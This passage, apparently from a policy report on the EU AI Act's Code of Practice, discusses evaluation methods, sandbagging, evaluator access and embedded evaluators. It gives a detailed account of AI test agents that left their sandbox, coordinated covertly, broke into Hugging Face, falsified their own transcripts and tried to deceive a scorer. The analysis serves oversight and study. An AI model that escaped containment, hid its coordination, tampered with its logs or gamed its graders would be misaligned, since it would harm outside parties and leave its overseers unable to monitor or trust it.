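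The method has been checked only on a small scale. A human rater compared 96 changed items with their originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. The dashboard is also easier to read than to interpret correctly. In a survey of 21 users, 20 were confident that they knew what the score represented, but only 10 were confident that they knew what it did *not* represent.

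The scores mostly measure how a model behaves, including whether it refuses, so they can't show whether it has reached a capability tier. A very able model with good refusals gets a high score. The dashboard lets users correct for this with the formula

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a general capability score and w is the weight that the user gives to capability. With w at 0.5, a model with s = 88 and c = 50 gets 66, while a weaker and less well-behaved model with s = 72 and c = 20 gets 76. With w at 0, the better-behaved model ranks higher. The choice of w is a judgement about whether to worry more about what a model can do or what it tends to do, and no benchmark can settle it. Emmerson and colleagues present the dashboard as a way to inspect evidence, and not as proof of legal compliance. The reworded requests would probably be most useful for the safeguard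 tests in Appendix 3.3.

### Comparing results between companies

The AI Office needs to know which companies' models deserve the most attention, but it can't tell from the results for biological risk, which GovAI found hard to compare. One reason for the difficulty is the choice of human baseline.

A baseline is what people achieve without the model. Suppose one company reports that novices with its model did twice as well as novices with only a search engine, and another reports that its model reached 60% of an expert's score. The Office can't tell from these figures which model adds more danger, even if both studies are excellent. The Code causes much of this problem because it requires each company to describe its method and, where applicable, compare results with human baselines, but lets each company choose the method and the baseline.

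GovAI recommends that companies report biological uplift in a standard format, report how well their safeguards resist biological misuse, and tie each capability threshold to a named response. Some of these recommendations would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. In a statement on the EU AI Act website, the Code's chairs call on the Office to keep explaining how to comply as the technology develops.

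Another approach converts different scores to one scale. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) maps each test's score to a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"). It reports eight dimensions separately, so good performance in one can't hide a failure in another. Some failures override the rest. For example, a system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets 0 for safety.

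The override comes closer to a pass mark than anything in the Code, but the framework still has to be validated in practice. On a shared scale, two companies could both report a 3 after running tests of very different difficulty, and their results would look comparable when they aren't. It would help more if every company ran at least one common test for each fixed risk, alongside the tests it designed for its own model. The Office could then use the common test to compare models and the other tests to examine each model in depth. The common test would have to be replaced often, and its questions would have to stay secret because companies would be tempted to train for it.

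### Models that recognise the test

These evaluations rely on a model behaving roughly the same in a test as it does elsewhere. A model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual on a test of its tendencies.

The Code treats this as a real possibility. Its definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and its list of risk sources includes a model's ability to detect evaluation. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise the risk of deception with techniques that are at least state of the art.

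If a model can recognise tests, the results could be badly distorted. Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 test runs, the company should expect two harmful acts instead of 20, and it would see none about 14% of the time. If the model recognised 99% of tests, the company would see none about 82% of the time. Over a million real tasks, the same model would do harm about 20,000 times. Running more of the same tests would not fix this, because it would only give the company a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

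In tests of ability, evaluators can fine-tune the model on correct solutions to similar tasks, which is one of the methods named in Appendix 3.2. This is a fairly good remedy if the model is holding back a skill, because the training may bring the skill out, and the model would have to resist the training itself to keep it hidden.

Fine-tuning helps much less with tests of tendencies, because training a model to behave differently changes what the test should measure. The Code offers several partial remedies for these tests. The team can read the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, and study its activations for signs that it doesn't write down. The team can also vary the setting to see whether the behaviour changes, and make the test more like ordinary use.

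Emmerson and colleagues built their longer scenarios partly to make it harder for models to recognise a test. Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 79 on the original items to 66 in the scenarios, which suggests that the original items made it look safer than it was. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 87 to 93. It may have behaved better because the danger was clearer in context, or because the scenario looked like a test. In one published example, the model is told that it is a "propaganda deployment system", which might well make a capable model suspicious.

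Reading the chain of thought works only while models write down their real reasons in a form that people can follow, which was already becoming less certain with GPT-6 Astra. The Code also asks companies to report the limits of their safeguards, and gives the example that training on bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify. A company that trains a model on examples from tests might accidentally teach it to behave well only in tests.

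The best check may be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, where nothing indicates a test. The monitoring that the Code requires after release can supply this evidence, but by then customers already have the model. A company could get some of the evidence earlier from its own staff's use of the model.

The Code sets no limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before a company must stop relying on the results. It leaves each company to account for this in the safety margin it chooses. A test that finds no sign of loss of control is therefore fairly weak evidence of safety, though a model's attempt to copy itself out of a test environment is a serious warning.

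### How much testing the AI Office can demand

The AI Office could respond to weak tests by demanding more and better ones, but EU law limits it to proportionate measures. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain what that could mean for model testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, and although they write in a personal capacity, the paper gives some idea of how the Office's staff approach the question.

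EU law asks whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced, and they apply each condition to an evaluation:

- A *suitable* evaluation tells the Office enough about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes between models, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. A test that every new model passes easily would fail on sensitivity.
- An evaluation is *necessary* if no less burdensome one is at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, and also intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
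- An evaluation is *balanced* if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what it tells the Office. This depends on the model's risk and the provider's size, and also on how far the provider caused its own constraints. A company that left only a week for testing could hardly complain that a month was too long.

HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In HonestCyberEval, testers plant a flaw and point the model to the relevant code. This takes few resources, but a model's success is weak evidence of what it could do in a real attack, because a real attacker gets no such help. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's work and covers more stages of an attack, but it takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and gives the most reliable statistics, but it apparently needs the most resources.

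The paper suggests that the Office could start with the cheap test and require the others only if it finds signs of higher risk. A model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. The Code has a similar sequence, in which worrying results from light tests lead to deeper assessment. Starting with the cheap test would also save developers of weaker models a lot of money. Mougan and colleagues add that the EU's precautionary principle favours continuing to test until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

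The approach relies on a model that fails the first test actually lacking the capability being tested. A model that detected the test and deliberately underperformed would look weak, and nobody would run the later tests that might reveal the sandbagging. The gap could be serious with a highly capable model, because the abilities that make it dangerous may also help it detect a test. The Office could reduce the problem by accepting an early failure as reassuring only after proper elicitation, including fine-tuning where the model is capable enough to make sandbagging plausible. The first test would then take more work, but still less than running all three.

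Proportionality also gives companies an argument against costly tests. Researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how informative an evaluation is, so a company could claim that its cheaper test is just as good, and the Office would have trouble proving otherwise. Mougan and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask evaluation developers to publish how their tests compare with others in burden and effectiveness. EU courts allow regulators some discretion in complex technical assessments, so the Office wouldn't need to be certain that a company's test was too weak for the risk, but it would need enough expertise to explain why.

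## Independent evaluators and their access to the company

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model for systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, these evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. The company must give them the kinds of access, time and resources that its own testing team needs, along with information such as the results of earlier tests.

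The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. If it kept the prompts, it could train its next model on them, and the evaluators would need a new test.

### How wide the exceptions are

A signatory can skip outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is similarly safe to a reference model, or if it has made reasonable efforts to secure a qualified evaluator and failed. In either case, it still has to run its own tests.

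The exception for similarly safe models will rarely cover a new flagship, because a flagship will usually beat the reference model by more than a negligible margin on at least one relevant benchmark. The exception will mostly cover updates and smaller, cheaper versions. But if a company compared each update only with the previous one, small gains could add up without outside testing. If each update scored one percentage point higher, the tenth would be ten points above the last model that outsiders had tested. The AI Office could prevent this by expecting companies to compare every update with the last model tested by outsiders.

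The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could also cover companies that offer terms evaluators won't accept, because the company writes the terms of the job. For example, a company might offer one week of access and forbid the evaluators to publish anything. Good evaluators may well decline, and the company could truthfully report that it asked and nobody accepted. The AI Office would therefore have to examine the offer as well as the search.

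The largest developers would struggle to use this exception. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, so qualified evaluators exist. A smaller provider has a better case. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that many evaluators are small organisations, so the big developers may have booked them all. A company that goes without outside evaluation is also less sure of its results, and should leave a wider safety margin.

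### What companies did in 2025

The Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers had each used outside evaluators for one model. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud read "Not Mentioned". The table below covers the other five, combining the Institute's findings with a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An API is a connection that lets outsiders send prompts to a model on the company's servers.

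| Model | Outside evaluators | Deepest access | Longest testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions, through an API | A week or less |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine organisations, including METR | A version without refusal training or filters | Two to three weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Not named | The model with its filters off | Three to five weeks |
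| Grok-4 (xAI) | Not named | A version without refusal training or filters | More than five weeks |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | A research body under China's industry ministry | A version without refusal training or filters | Not given |

Under the Code, 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had less time, although both models came out after the EU's duties began to apply. Grok-4's evaluators had the most time, according to xAI's own answer to a survey, but xAI didn't name them, so nobody can ask them to confirm it.

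The companies also kept a good deal of control over what the public learned. Google DeepMind's own experts rated the severity of the evaluators' findings and then wrote the reports. OpenAI had the final say on which excerpts went into its system card, though METR published a full report separately. Anthropic let evaluators publish after it had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

The outside check on GPT-5 had two further weaknesses. The external tests finished only after OpenAI had broadly deployed the model to its own staff, so the results came too late to affect that decision. One of the nine testing organisations was also Microsoft's red team, which is hardly independent because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

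### Three levels of access

The Code calls for "appropriate" access, but companies and evaluators can disagree about what that means. Charnock and colleagues try to make the word more precise by separating what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how much time they have.

With *black-box* access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's chain of thought. *Grey-box* access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. *White-box* access adds the full activations and the gradients, which show how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would change its output. The paper combines these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

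| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, including versions without refusal training, and switch filters off | Risky topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tune the model, see token probabilities and the filters' responses | How the company ran its own evaluations | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
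| AL3 | Examine activations and gradients, test the filters separately | Full internal reports, detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Evaluators at AL1 will probably find only the obvious dangers, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, and backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

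AL2 helps evaluators find hidden abilities, which fine-tuning can bring out, and rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-token answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. With token probabilities, the evaluator can see the 0.1% probability after asking once. This works less well for long answers, because the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways, and an evaluator can infer little about the others from the probability of one exact wording.

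AL3 lets evaluators look for sandbagging in a model's activations, even if its written reasoning shows no sign of it. But the evidence for this comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

Deeper access creates more security risks. Evaluators who see token probabilities may be able to infer a model's size and architecture, and with gradients they might reconstruct some of its parameters. A leaked list of successful jailbreaks would directly help criminals. Even at AL1, a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyber-attack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

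The paper's main remedy is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators work through an API or at the company's offices, with expiring accounts and activity logs. It calls AL2 "clearly within reach" with those precautions. That seems fair, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each already offered outsiders some of what AL2 includes.

The paper treats AL1 as the minimum that the Code requires, which looks too low for most models that need outside evaluation. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to fine-tune a model if the misusers in the company's scenarios could do so, but AL1 access doesn't include fine-tuning. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and for models that pose little systemic risk, but the Code already excuses many of those from outside evaluation. AL2 would be a better minimum for the rest.

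More access also doesn't make up for too little time. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model but has to finish within a week will probably run existing tests rather than design new ones.

### Scoring evaluators on skill and independence

The AI Office wants to assess outside evaluators as well as the access they get. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence needed by outside evaluators that providers engage. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended the workshop online on 15 July.

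At the meeting, the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the field of the risk, have the skills to evaluate models, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, records positive feedback, questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied during the meeting and in a written report, which it describes as its current view and subject to change.

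Financial independence is hard to score because the provider often pays for the evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from one company. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They also point out that many skilled evaluators come from AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. The criteria of expertise and financial independence can therefore conflict.

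A minimum score for each criterion would be safer than a combined total. Suppose the Office gave up to ten points for each criterion and added them up. A team that depends on one client, with nine points for skill and three for independence, would tie with a team that has six for each. A less skilled evaluator may miss a danger, but a dependent one may find it and play it down, which extra skill doesn't prevent.

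A high minimum standard for evaluators would also make it easier for a company to claim that it couldn't find a qualified one, because fewer would qualify. The Office could respond by expecting such a company to use the best evaluator available and explain the evaluator's shortcomings in its Model Report.

The scoring also has legal limits. The Commission derives the role of outside evaluators from Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate risks, but that provision doesn't mention them. The Code explicitly requires them, but Meta didn't sign it, so the company could try to show that its internal tests are enough. The July workshop also didn't cover the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations under Article 92(3).

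### Evaluators inside the company

Even an independent evaluator with deep access to a model learns little about how its developer uses it. In the GovAI white paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that evaluators should work inside the company. (Three of these researchers also wrote the January paper on access levels, and a fourth, Markus Anderljung, helped to draft the Code.) *Embedded evaluation* gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

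METR ran the first pilot in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Under the white paper's proposal, embedded evaluators would start with three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models remain aligned throughout development and use. To assess the monitoring, they would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff review the flags properly.

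A hypothetical example shows why evaluators need to examine models, records and staff together. Suppose a company's monitor covers 90% of what its agents do and flags 80% of the harmful acts it covers, and staff respond properly to 70% of those flags. The company then deals properly with only about half of all harmful acts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). Evaluators need system records to measure the first figure. To measure the second, they have to make a model misbehave in front of the monitor. For the third, they need the history of past flags and frank conversations with the staff who handle them. An evaluator who tested only the model and its monitor would find only the 80% figure, which overstates the share of harmful acts the company deals with properly.

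Embedded evaluators could also find some of the failures that Ball and Ramakrishnan thought no model evaluation would reveal, such as a company quietly abolishing its safety committee.

The Code has no single rule for outsiders who both evaluate models and audit a company's risk management. Appendix 3.5 covers outside evaluation of models, while the Code mentions outside auditors of risk management only under the responsibility for assurance, and only where appropriate. An embedded team could do both jobs, but a signatory can comply with Appendix 3.5 without letting evaluators into its offices.

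*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar progression from testing systems to checking companies. It proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. Unlike the access levels in the January paper, these cover the developer's practices as well as its models.

### What the companies have promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, because they are key to verifying that developers follow their own safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. The leaders of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

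Evaluators quickly set out what they thought such promises should include. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
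- The company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company can't retaliate over unflattering results, for example by suing the evaluators, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data.

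The independence condition lets a company pay its evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Paid evaluators still have a reason to please the company, which is probably why the condition on retaliation also covers funding.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, followed on 30 September with *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The paper concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. For example, if a company claims that its monitor reads everything its coding agents do, the evaluators would look for an agent that the monitor misses. This gives them a clear task and makes the results easier to report, but they could miss a danger about which the company has made no claim. The GovAI authors hope that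 embedded evaluators will eventually investigate more widely and find problems that nobody thought to ask about.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and the planned investigations, but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and didn't mention Altman's pledge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies promised in that accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This promise is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring one evaluator to read documents off site. Mowshowitz hopes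 that OpenAI will move from its first phase to the fuller arrangement.

### Capture, confidentiality and publication

An evaluator who depends on a company may come to share its views, even without a bribe. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1 for this risk. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and the open letter cites it as a model. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his mocking example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

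Stricter disclosure and a ban on taking such jobs for a year or two would deal with much of this, but Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. A company may not invite back an evaluator who writes a harsh report, and rules about shares or salaries wouldn't change that. The problem seems worse for embedded evaluators, because they work beside the same staff for months and can't do their job at all once the company shuts them out. Having several organisations inside at once would help, since removing only the harshest critic would attract attention, but a legal right of access would help more.

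The company has its own worries about secrecy, because evaluators on site will come across more sensitive information than they would through an API, sometimes by accident. The GovAI paper by Charnock and colleagues suggests supervising evaluators' activity, restricting what they can take away, and having them wait before they join a competitor. But some supervision could undermine the candid one-to-one conversations with staff that the AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have. An engineer is less likely to admit that warnings go unread if a manager is listening. The company could supervise access to weights and code but not the interviews.

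Both groups would give evaluators much stronger publication rights than companies offered in 2025. The GovAI proposal calls for detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions were material to their conclusions. The Forum would make redaction temporary and allow it only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is probably the easiest ground to abuse, because a company can call almost any detail of its training or monitoring a trade secret. A note that a redaction affects the conclusions would at least warn readers without revealing the secret.

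Embedded evaluators also need to know whom to tell if they find something serious a week before release. The GovAI paper proposes that they go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body. They would go to a government body with particularly serious or unresolved concerns if everything else had failed, a step the paper describes as likely to develop as the practice matures. There is a good case for signatories of the Code to add this step now, because the AI Office may not see the Model Report until the day of release, and a warning that stays with the board could reach the Office too late.

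On 27 November, the AI Office raised many of these issues in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. The call asks what access evaluators should have, for how long, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay their reports. It also asks whether a regulator such as the Office should grade embedded evaluators publicly, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods. Rotation would make capture less likely, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

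The workshop will discuss the "state of the art" in embedded evaluation. The phrase has legal weight because the Code requires state-of-the-art model evaluations. If the Office concludes that testing a model for loss of control now requires employee-like access, it could expect signatories to provide that access without having to rewrite the Code. Companies could fairly object if the evaluators wanted to examine staff and management, since Appendix 3.5 covers only the evaluation of models.

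## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the duty to report incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Companies run evaluations to learn whether a model is dangerous before it does any harm, but this evaluation itself led to harm. The incident is a hard case for Article 55(1)(c), the duty to report serious incidents.

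### From a test to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and could install software only through a package server on OpenAI's network. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities.

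*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, examines what the agents did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages on the package server. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

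OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the attack. On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet. They later found Hugging Face users' credentials that were publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

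Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led staff to agents attacking the company's internal systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

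### What OpenAI knew earlier

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

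On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed the package server, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other, or why this mattered.

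This account comes from OpenAI, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the earlier incidents or the company's response. The account is easier to believe because it is unflattering to OpenAI, which accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, reporting that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

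The company already had the useful information, but it hadn't reached the people who decided whether to resume testing. A better hacking test would not have fixed this. Process duties are meant to prevent this sort of failure by making someone responsible for collecting such reports and giving that person the authority to stop a test.

### Why the agents attacked

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

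Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, so they did not need to steal them. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. So they looked for a way to make a false solution look genuine, and some of them went to Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this raised the agents' scores.

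Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but it still had a goal to reach. OpenAI also found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded similar cheating, which increased during the run.

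The difference in motive affects what a company should do next. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have responded by keeping the answers off the internet. But an agent that tries to deceive its scorer might do so in any task it expects to be graded on, including tests for the Code's other risks.

The conclusion warrants some caution. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the report states that it mentions every important redaction. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000 for the work. The finding on motive is still better supported than OpenAI's first statement, which the company released one day after linking its agents to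 the attack.

### How the test became a hazard

The intrusion involved two separate failures: the agents behaved badly, and OpenAI's containment did not hold. Hugging Face would probably have been fine if the agents had given up on an impossible task or if the sandbox had contained them.

The test also made both failures more likely, because OpenAI had removed safeguards, given the agents a great deal of computing time, and asked them to hack. The Code's elicitation standard calls for a very similar setup, so a provider that follows it will sometimes create the most dangerous version of its model in existence.

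Companies should still test thoroughly, because otherwise they would release models without knowing what they could do. A company can treat a capability test as a risky use of the model and decide on the containment beforehand. The difficulty is that choosing a strong enough sandbox requires knowing how capable the model is, which is what the test is meant to measure. The company could start from the previous model's results and add a generous safety margin.

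It could also leave its monitoring on. Unlike a filter that blocks attacks, a monitor that alerts a person need not spoil a hacking test. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its commercial products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have measured the models' full abilities and still stopped the attack on the first day.

Anthropic disclosed a simpler containment failure on 30 July. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 of its own test runs, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and found that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, so the models did not need an unknown flaw to get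 out. The case is weaker evidence of bad behaviour by the models than OpenAI's, since a model told to attack a simulated network may not realise that it has reached a real one. It is stronger evidence about company processes, because Anthropic found the breaches only when it went back to look. Other developers may have had similar breaches without knowing.

### What a provider must report

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

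- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined. Article 55(1)(c) sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay".

Commitment 9 of the Code is more precise. A signatory has to send an initial report within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved:

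| What the incident led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as to report a cyber-attack, probably because an attack may still be spreading and the authorities can do more with an early warning.

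A signatory must report an incident if it knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and, eventually, the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

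The OpenAI case shows why record-keeping is harder with agents than with most products. Some agents tried to alter the transcripts of their own activity because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI staff also wiped the first message board when they rebuilt the package server during their security work, although they had preserved its storage. To meet Commitment 9, a signatory needs logs that its own agents can't edit and a rule that staff copy the evidence before they repair anything.

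### Whether the intrusion was a serious incident

Nobody died, and Hugging Face kept operating, so two of the Act's four kinds of harm drop out. The agents did read private data, which could breach data protection law if it included personal data. But OpenAI describes the data as limited, and the Commission seems to have larger harms in mind. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, it counts only rights infringements that are significant and large in scale, according to A&O Shearman. (That guidance concerns a different article, but it interprets the same definition.)

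The remaining possibility is serious harm to property. Hugging Face had to clean up compromised servers and replace stolen credentials, which must have taken time and money. It is unclear from the Act's wording alone whether this counts as serious harm to property, since a lawyer could argue that no property was damaged.

The duty to report is much clearer under the Code than under the Act. The Code's five-day category covers serious breaches and cyber-attacks, and in this incident agents ran code on 41 of another company's servers and took its credentials. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had promised to report this kind of incident even if it could dispute whether the legal definition applied. Meta hasn't signed, so in the same position it could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

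*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Models that are still in testing

The larger legal difficulty is that most of the agents' work came from a model that was never on the market. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models before their release. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, therefore thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, complain that the current rules don't apply to the testing phase.

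The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model's retirement. In October, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

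Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the intrusion fits this exception poorly, so it may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data, and OpenAI never planned to test anything on Hugging Face. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exception applies to a model that escapes from a contained test.

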